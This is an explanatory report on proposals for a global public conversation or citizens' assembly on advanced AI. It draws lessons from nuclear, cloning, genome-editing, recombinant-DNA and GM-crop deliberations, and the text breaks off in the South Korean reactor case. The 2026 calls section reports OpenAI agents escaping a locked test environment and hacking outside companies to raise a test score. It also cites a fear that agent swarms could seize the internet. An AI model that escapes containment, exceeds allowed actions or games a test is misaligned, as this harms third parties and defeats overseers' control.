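# Calls for a global public conversation on advanced AI: what such deliberation has achieved and how it could be organised

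## What is being asked for, and why

Since 2023, AI companies, scientists, campaigners and United Nations advisers have called for a worldwide conversation about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable AI systems and possible successors that would outperform people at most tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and somebody has to decide how fast they may go, what limits apply and who gets the gains. Those calling for a conversation mostly agree that the companies should not decide this alone, but they agree much less on who should take part.

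### Who would do the talking

Some of these calls are for talks between governments. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is mainly of this kind. Officials speak for their states, and the public learns later what they agreed.

Others mean consultation, which asks organisations or the public for their views without requiring participants to discuss them with one another. In a small example, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the intelligence age*, and gave an email address for feedback. Consultation is cheap and open, but the people who respond are self-selected.

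Deliberation by ordinary people is more demanding, because participants hear evidence, give reasons to one another and may change their minds before they judge, as a trial jury does. Organisers usually pick them by sortition, a lottery with quotas so that the group resembles the population. If women make up 51% of a country's adults, about 51 of 100 seats go to women. A citizens' assembly is such a group that meets over several days and writes recommendations. Ireland's 2016 assembly on abortion led to a referendum that changed the constitution. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) lists it among the famous cases and reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has documented close to 600 lottery-based deliberations in 20 years.

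A mini-public is any group of ordinary people that stands in for a larger public. Irish-style assemblies and deliberative polls are both examples. In a deliberative poll, pollsters question a random sample, let the same people read and discuss, then question them again. If support for a ban rises from 40% to 55%, the finding is the 15-point increase. Community assemblies are looser. They are local meetings, often open to anyone, that work from shared materials and report into a wider process. For example, a village meeting might discuss the same booklet as meetings in fifty other countries.

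These distinctions are less clear in practice. The report behind the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* came from a one-day event where 99 people discussed data and AI with expert input. They deliberated, but they attended as stakeholders and were not chosen by lottery.

A deliberation also needs a commissioner, the body that orders or pays for it and usually sets the question, as a parliament might when it asks an assembly about pensions. Docking is the formal or informal connection between a deliberation and an institution that can act on the results. *Brussels workshop exploring options for global citizens assembly on AI* (Davies, 2024) took the term from the evaluators of the 2021 Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) describes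 how a mixed group of activists, academics and practitioners organised it for COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Mulki Devi, an assembly member and farmer from the Indian state of Bihar, spoke on the summit's first day, according to the Global Assembly's report (2022). A speaking slot like hers is about the loosest form of docking, whereas the Irish referendum was a tight form.

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

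The best-known early call came in OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company hoped for "a global conversation" about how to govern AGI systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly and how to share access fairly. It also wanted "public consultation for major decisions". OpenAI named no host, date or format and made no promise about what it would do with the answers, so a reader could take the post as a request for diplomacy, a comment period or a world assembly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in an interview that Landemore and colleagues recall, describing a "dream scenario" in which all humans would take part in a global deliberation on how to govern AI. In a later policy paper, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that the conversation "must ultimately be global", and in *AI progress and recommendations* it counts whether the whole field should slow down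 among "global decisions".

Landemore and colleagues gave the first detailed answer within months. They were replying to Altman and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI hype, who both told the US Congress in May 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, but did not mention the public. Landemore and colleagues want the UN to commission a global assembly that would agree on boundaries for AI and draft a universal bill of rights, which local assemblies would then turn into policy for their jurisdictions. This is a request for public deliberation in the full sense, because it names a commissioner and a task. Their model is the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans with an online platform that drew 5 million visitors. The European Commission backed that conference, but no equivalent body exists at the global level.

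In 2024 the organisation Connected by Data ran a design lab on a global citizens' assembly on AI. Its *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* linked the idea to a principle from the UN's advisory body on AI, that AI should be governed "for all, by all". *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), also by Connected by Data, outlines the lab's options, which include a network of local dialogues with a common framework and a body that would pay for AI sessions inside existing citizens' assemblies. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) announced that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly would address climate first and begin on AI in early 2026. The assembly was launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel directs it and Wilson runs Iswe, an organisation working to establish it,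 so their essay is partly promotional.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence drew far more signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, released it on 22 October, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until scientists broadly agree the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories in total. Some interpreted the statement differently from others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium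 in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The statement makes public buy-in a condition but does not define how to measure it. The institute offered a US poll, summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), in which 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president described this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that appears to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including the undecided. One of the institute's co-founders added that it had asked "humanity", although it had polled only one country. Deliberative polls in several countries would be one way to measure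 public buy-in.

In 2026 AI development sped up and the first serious accidents occurred. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman then said that developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden" around new capabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives as a second reason that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.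 This is one executive's guess, but if he is even roughly right, a public conversation that takes five years to arrange will come too late to influence the decisions it is about.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories (soon more than 1,200) asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they want the ability to slow this research but are not yet asking anyone to do so. The text mentions "society at large" only as a party that may need more time. However, in comments collected in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, says he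 wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress, which he considers impossible while the public lacks information about what the companies are training.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between those countries and authoritarian ones. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, but none of his steps would organise that deliberation. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI and pacing, which again leaves the matter to companies and regulators. Even the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws addressed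 their appeal to the companies, urging them to work together in a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

As the calls became more urgent and specific, they mostly stopped including a role for the public. The 2026 texts give a reason to hold a public deliberation, and pacing might provide the time, but only the citizens' assembly proposals explicitly call for one.

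### Why ask the public

The moral argument is that if a technology could harm everyone, everyone has a claim to a say in whether to run the risk. Mulki Devi made this case in Glasgow for those who suffer most from climate change, and OpenAI concedes the principle for AI when it writes that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity". The principle rules out leaving the choice to the developers, but it does not by itself favour an assembly over an election or a treaty.

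Experts can also answer only part of the question. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he also fears that people could lose control of it. An engineer might estimate how much an extra year of testing would reduce that danger. Whether the added safety is worth delaying the cures by a year depends on what people value, and someone with a terminal illness may weigh it differently from the parent of a healthy toddler. Larger questions also depend on values, such as what humanity should aim for in the long run. The proposed "long reflection" would be a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, debates those aims before doing anything irreversible.

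Another argument is that affected people have relevant knowledge. Devi told the summit how changes in heat and rainfall leave crops to rot in the field and how this affects farmers' finances, details that a climate model does not contain. The argument applies well to AI already used in call centres and schools, but it is much weaker for superintelligence because nobody has lived with it.

Finally, governments may need a mandate. Slowing AI down would cost investors money and might lose a country its lead, and politicians seldom impose such losses without some sign of public support. Landemore and colleagues hold that the public is more likely to accept recommendations from randomly selected citizens, and Ireland is their best evidence. But Ireland could put the question to a national vote, which has no global equivalent. Patel and Wilson credit more than 200 climate assemblies with driving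 more ambitious climate action, but do not demonstrate the causal link.

### The objections

The obvious objection is that the public already has elected representatives. That is a fair point within one country, because voters can't choose or remove the members of an assembly as they can members of a parliament. This is a good reason for an assembly to advise and to leave decisions to governments or voters, as Ireland did. The objection is much weaker across borders, because voters in Nairobi or Dhaka elect nobody with authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

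Some supporters of public participation doubt the global version for a different reason. In a paper, DemocracyNext, a non-profit that works on citizens' assemblies, questions the proposals for a world assembly on AI and prefers local and regional engagement. This seems right for decisions about AI in a city's schools or hospitals. But a city panel cannot decide whether a company on another continent trains a more powerful model, which is why Landemore and colleagues want deliberation at both the local and global levels.

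Citizens would not need technical expertise to take part, because they would hear from specialists and then judge which risks are worth taking. Nobody proposes that they choose training methods. The specialists also disagree about the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is among the most pessimistic, describes expert opinion as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. More technical training has evidently not resolved this disagreement. Wolfe's complaint about information is a more serious problem than the technical difficulty of the subject. The companies hold most of the relevant facts, and a panel cannot weigh what they keep secret, however well its members understand the technology.

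Delay is a stronger objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Global Citizens' Assembly planned to start on AI more than a year after its launch, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei gives for the botnet he describes. But governments can require audits and outside evaluators now while the public discusses longer-range questions. Delay also favours developers if they can keep working in the meantime. The prohibition that the October 2025 signatories want would make them stop until the public agreed.

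That raises the suspicion that talk gives cover to developers who carry on, and there is plenty of reason for it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that while their chief executives endorsed pacing, Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and induces others to race too. Supporters of deliberation can reply only in part, by asking for two commitments at the start: a date by which whoever commissions the deliberation will answer its recommendations, and a statement of what developers will hold back until then. OpenAI offered neither when it called for a global conversation in 2023.

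## International talks on nuclear weapons, cloning and genome editing

Calls for international talks about a dangerous technology date back at least to the atomic bomb. Governments later negotiated over nuclear weapons and human cloning, and scientific academies tried to lead a global discussion of heritable genome editing, which makes changes to DNA that pass to later generations. Almost no ordinary people took part in these talks, so the talks are weak evidence about citizens' assemblies, but they are good evidence about what happens when countries with different interests and beliefs try to agree on a technology.

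### Nuclear weapons

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, a year before Hiroshima. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. Bohr thought he had influenced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the main effect of their meeting was to suggest to the president that Bohr might be a security risk.

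After the war the idea became official policy for a few months. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on atomic energy, and a State Department committee asked consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer to design a scheme for it. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, assumed that inspection alone would not stop cheating, because a country with its own bomb-capable plant could always claim a peaceful purpose. A UN authority would therefore own all the raw material and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among countries so that no country gained an advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in phases, but only once the authority existed.

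President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had also toughened the plan so that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey first, while the Americans gave up very little at that stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their technical progress and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

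The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had bombs at the time. In December ten commission members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. Both countries' weapons programmes had continued throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

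Accounts differ on whether the American offer was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study that Congress published in the 1970s, presents it as an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian who thinks Baruch may have designed it as propaganda, and they conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for show. They also doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed weaknesses that Soviet leaders considered vital to hide. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later confirmed this concern about inspections, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

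Scientists then organised their own talks. In 1955 a manifesto by Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger. The businessman Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for the first meeting, which took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where he had a lodge. The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, in private and nominally as individuals, but governments kept some control. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe a Chinese delegation under political control and American participants who stayed in close contact with the White House. The meetings cost little. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American group estimated its needs for 1963 at $50,000 and in most years managed on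 about half that.

Public protest grew over the same years, mainly because of fallout. In 1954 an American test called Bravo, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, and one of the crew died. The National Security Archive (2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower already felt the pressure in 1954, when he complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

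In March 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing and challenged the other nuclear powers to follow. Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating, so experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the episode as a case of cooperation that partly succeeded and then failed.

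Talks on a permanent ban on all nuclear tests stalled over inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send people to look. They had usually asked for 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both leaders wanted a deal badly enough to leave underground tests out of it. The treaty their countries signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

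The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its first three signatories, which the National Security Archive considers an important success for public health. It did not slow the arms race. The Arms Control Association points out in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that underground tests became routine and continued for three more decades. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

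Historians disagree over how much Pugwash contributed. Karnofsky finds the case for its influence fairly strong, partly because people closely involved in the negotiations credited it. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but say only that it may have influenced policy directly. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* calls its impact on world politics "modest". Private meetings leave few records, and some surviving testimony comes from interested parties. A 1972 Soviet assessment, quoted in slides hosted by the physics institute ICTP, traces several treaties, including the test ban, to Pugwash proposals. Its author led the Soviet Pugwash group and, as Evangelista and colleagues note, was trying to justify continued government support.

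The best-known example for the test ban, the "black box", is also weaker than it looks. It was a sealed package of instruments that would record tremors without foreign inspectors, and Rethinking Security (2025), a British peace and security network, credits the idea to a 1962 Pugwash meeting. But black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the 1963 treaty left legal. The idea may have kept negotiators talking, but it did not supply the terms they agreed on. Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American participants worked hard to persuade their Soviet counterparts that such defences could dangerously undermine deterrence, and the Soviet position did change.

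Protest and expert talks probably depended on each other. The physicist Frank von Hippel briefly cites the 1963 treaty as an example of politicians listening to scientists, which he thinks is more likely when the public is engaged (von Hippel 2025, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*). Campaigners put pressure on governments to stop testing, and scientists could tell governments what a ban would require. Kennedy also wanted the treaty because he hoped it would isolate China, which was close to having a nuclear bomb.

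### Human cloning

The cloning talks began with far more agreement, since almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, the production of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against it. The committee opened its first session in February 2002 with a day of evidence from five specialists in genetics and bioethics, and then diplomats took over.

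Countries split over therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells for research or treatment and do not place it in a womb. People who believe that human life begins with the embryo object to this even more strongly than to reproductive cloning, because they see it as creating a life in order to destroy it. Others see it as a way to save patients. Costa Rica proposed a treaty against all human cloning. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, 45 countries, including the United States, Spain and Nigeria, sponsored a draft resolution supporting a total ban in 2003. Fourteen countries, including Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival draft because they wanted each country to make its own decision on therapeutic cloning.

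Neither group would accept a treaty limited to what they agreed on. In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79. The General Assembly cut the delay to one year. In November 2004 diplomats avoided another damaging vote by giving up on a treaty and agreeing to write a non-binding declaration.

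The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The votes in favour came from 44% of the UN's 191 members. The declaration calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the need to protect human life. Supporters could read this as a total ban, but South Africa, which abstained, argued that therapeutic cloning protects human life and is therefore consistent with the declaration.

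Delegates' explanations after the vote, in the United Nations press record, show how little changed. Britain, Japan and South Korea said that the vote would not affect their policies. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's delegate said that there was still unanimity against reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the original plan. Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life. President Bush welcomed the result, writing in The Washington Times (2005) that the world had "now spoken clearly", although 107 of the 191 members did not vote for the text.

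A treaty banning only reproductive cloning was probably within reach in 2002. It failed because opponents of embryo research feared that such a treaty would make cloning embryos for research look acceptable, and they preferred no treaty at all. Supporters of the research were equally unwilling to give it up to secure a ban on reproductive cloning, which few of them intended to do.

### Heritable genome editing

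By 2015 researchers had CRISPR, a cheap, precise tool for changing DNA. Most uses affect only the patient, but changes to eggs, sperm or embryos could be passed on by any resulting child. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington with several hundred participants from about 20 countries.

The organisers pointed to earlier disputes, such as the one over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, in which a range of interested groups had helped find solutions. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), accepted further research but called any attempt to start a pregnancy with edited cells irresponsible until safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

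The summit did not say how anyone could meet that condition. "Societal" could mean the country where the clinic is or the whole world. "Broad consensus" could mean a majority, or the absence of serious objection, which the cloning talks had failed to achieve on a closely related question. Nobody had the job of measuring opinion or announcing a result. The summit itself could not test for consensus because, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out, its organisers had not designed it to reach one. The presidents of the academies offered in a separate note to set up "a continuing forum" (Cicerone, Dzau and colleagues (2015), in *Statement by the Co-Sponsoring Presidents of the Summit on Human Gene Editing*), but someone would still have to decide when the debate was settled.

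In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The news broke on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong, whose closing statement recalled the 2015 condition (National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018)). He Jiankui had gone ahead without any consensus. The academies had no power to enforce their condition, which depended on scientists choosing to follow it.

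Two proposals set out how a global discussion of genome editing could be organised. In 2018 the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut called for a global observatory, a network that would track gene editing and bring in views from outside science. It would have widened the debate but had no authority to settle it. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global citizens' assembly in *Science*. Participants would meet for a week or more, and a committee drawn from different interests would check that the evidence was balanced. They suggested asking the assembly whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing.

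The planned world assembly on genome editing was to have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policy-makers or activists in the field, according to Wellcome Connecting Science, the public engagement arm of a British genome research campus. The University of Canberra led the project with a documentary company and several partners, which in 2020 were still looking for money and support, according to CRISPR Medicine News. The assembly appears never to have met, but smaller national juries met in Australia and Britain. The British jury had 22 members, and the Innovative Genomics Institute notes that all of them had first-hand experience of genetic conditions. This made them well placed to judge the value of a cure, but they could not represent the public in Britain or worldwide.

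In 2025, ten years after the Washington summit, the condition of societal consensus was still unmet, and no body existed that could say whether it had been met. That May, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which would be easier to apply than the consensus condition because it has a fixed term. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing* (2025), Dryzek, who led the assembly project, writes that people widely agree the public should take part but that questions remain about how to organise it. He now doubts that random selection by itself produces a representative conversation.

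### Ideological division and the comparison with AI

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban despite deep ideological division, because fallout harmed both populations and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. They reached agreement once the treaty no longer required inspections. The cloning talks failed even though many countries on opposite sides were allies, because each side cared more about research cloning, which they disputed, than about reproductive cloning, which they all opposed. Anyone organising talks on AI should probably look for a narrow point that rivals already accept and avoid adding a second subject. The result may be a limited treaty like that of 1963, which addressed the most obvious harm, fallout, but did not stop the arms race.

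Several features of the nuclear case also apply to AI. Both technologies promise benefits as well as danger, so a simple ban would sacrifice those benefits. Whoever is ahead must give something up first, as the Americans would have had to in 1946, and the rival has reason to distrust any proposed order of steps. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access, but evaluators from a rival country would raise Khrushchev's objection, because an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is following the rules can also see how advanced its work is.

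Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and early nuclear technology, beginning with the fact that companies build AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology. Talks among governments alone would therefore leave out the people running the laboratories. A large training run also produces no fallout for a neighbouring country to measure. A nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can survive an attack and strike back, but AI has no obvious point at which being further ahead stops being useful. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more open than the bomb project, but that difference has since shrunk because the leading companies now keep much of their work secret.

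The public also had Hiroshima and the fishing boat as examples of the harm nuclear weapons could do. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed a real loss of control, but it is much harder to picture than a man dying of radiation. Protest on the scale of the 1950s may need an example people can picture.

Genome editing is the closest parallel to the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement's "strong public buy-in" has the same defect as the "broad societal consensus" sought for genome editing, because the statement doesn't say who would judge whether it exists. A company that wanted to go ahead and its critics could each cite a poll that supported their position, and no institution would have the authority to decide between them.

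## Public deliberations that decided, or failed to decide, a technology dispute

The academies that debated genome editing asked for a consensus that no institution could certify. City and national governments often have the authority to settle technology disputes, and some have consulted the public first. A city council in Massachusetts did this for recombinant DNA in 1976, the British government for genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003, and South Korea's president for two nuclear reactors in 2017. The council and the president followed their panels' recommendations. The British consultation involved far more people but had much less effect on the decision.

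### Recombinant DNA: Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists worldwide to postpone the two most worrying kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them.

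That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists came, 60 of them from outside the United States, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended. On the last night the organisers drafted a statement that let most work resume under safeguards, and the participants voted on it the next morning. One scientist protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, but only four or five voted against it. The day after the vote, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it supported.

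The scientists agreed this quickly partly because the organisers kept the agenda short, leaving out ethics to concentrate on laboratory hazards. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* points out that this narrow focus justified letting scientists govern themselves, since only they could solve a technical problem. The organisers also excluded biological weapons, saying that a 1972 convention already covered them, but South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they expected the subject to cause alarm. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with the techniques discussed there.

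The public was also absent from the Asilomar meeting. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter insisting on a public role, but attendees never formally discussed it, although they received copies. Lawyers invited to speak at the meeting warned that the public would demand a say anyway. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists regulating themselves, more than any specific rule.

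In June 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at "P3", the second-highest of four containment levels. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also ordered a review board.

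The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members without a lottery, approaching residents "from different walks of life", including a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. He explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. The board had nine members at first and eight voting members after the health commissioner gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest.

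The board's remit was limited to whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. Over four months its members heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and critics (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*). In December they recommended that the research go ahead under NIH guidelines and some stricter local conditions. The most important condition required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory. Institutions also had to monitor workers for escaped organisms and investigate unusual illnesses.

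On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to put the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set up a permanent committee to inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Scientists on both sides of the dispute praised the board. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, saying that its members had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had only one reservation, which was that he thought the bacterial requirement strict enough for the highest containment level. Lay people had evidently understood a technical dispute well enough to satisfy the experts involved. But they had unusual help from dissenting scientists in Cambridge. Park and Thacher, writing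 in Science for the People's magazine, believe these scientists made it much easier for the board to question what Harvard and the NIH told it.

The extra caution may have been unnecessary. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain could turn into a dangerous gut bacterium, and the NIH began to relax its national rules at the end of 1978. The board could not have known this. It also did not try to settle the wider argument about genetic engineering, writing in its report that the social and ethical questions went beyond its task and needed "the broadest possible dialogue".

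### GM Nation?

The British government attempted a broad public dialogue in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. A board set up for the purpose ran the debate, called "GM Nation?". Over about six weeks that summer, organisers and local groups held public meetings across the country. The Open University puts the number at between 400 and 700, and McCarthy (2003), in *GM crops?*, gives 675. Participants received an introductory booklet and a video that most of them seem to have ignored, and could fill in a questionnaire on paper or online.

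The organisers received 36,557 completed forms. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food.

Anyone could fill in a form, so people who already disliked GM food may have been the most likely to do so. To find out whether a "silent majority" thought differently, the organisers recruited ten discussion groups from the general population. They excluded anyone who knew a lot about the controversy or was involved in it. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate.

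The most common answer on the questionnaires was "never", but the official report's conclusion about the general population was milder. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), people "would prefer caution" and did not want GM crops to go ahead without further trials, firm regulation and demonstrated benefits to society.

Ten small groups can't show how common a view is, so the debate's independent evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people as soon as it ended. Only 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, but 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries. The questionnaire and the survey asked different questions, so the difference between the questionnaire's 54% and the survey's 36% is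 only a rough measure of self-selection. The results still suggest that the open debate exaggerated outright opposition but reflected people's worries fairly accurately.

The official report also found that attitudes hardened as people learned more about GM, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). Learning about GM may have made people more sceptical, but people who were already sceptical may also have been keener to learn, and the open meetings could not separate the two effects. Holding two meetings with the same recruited people was a better test, although a small one.

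BBC News reported that ministers had promised only to consider the responses before deciding. Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. The official report recorded a belief that the debate was "only a camouflage" and that the government would ignore the results. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, subject to conditions, and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape. The maize's manufacturer abandoned it within weeks.

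### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after pledging to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were already about 30% complete, and the project had reportedly cost $1.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. His government set up an independent commission to organise a deliberative poll rather than cancelling the reactors outright, and Moon promised to respect its recommendation, Aju Business Daily reported. The state-owned builder stopped work for three months during this process, and estimated that the pause would cost it about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

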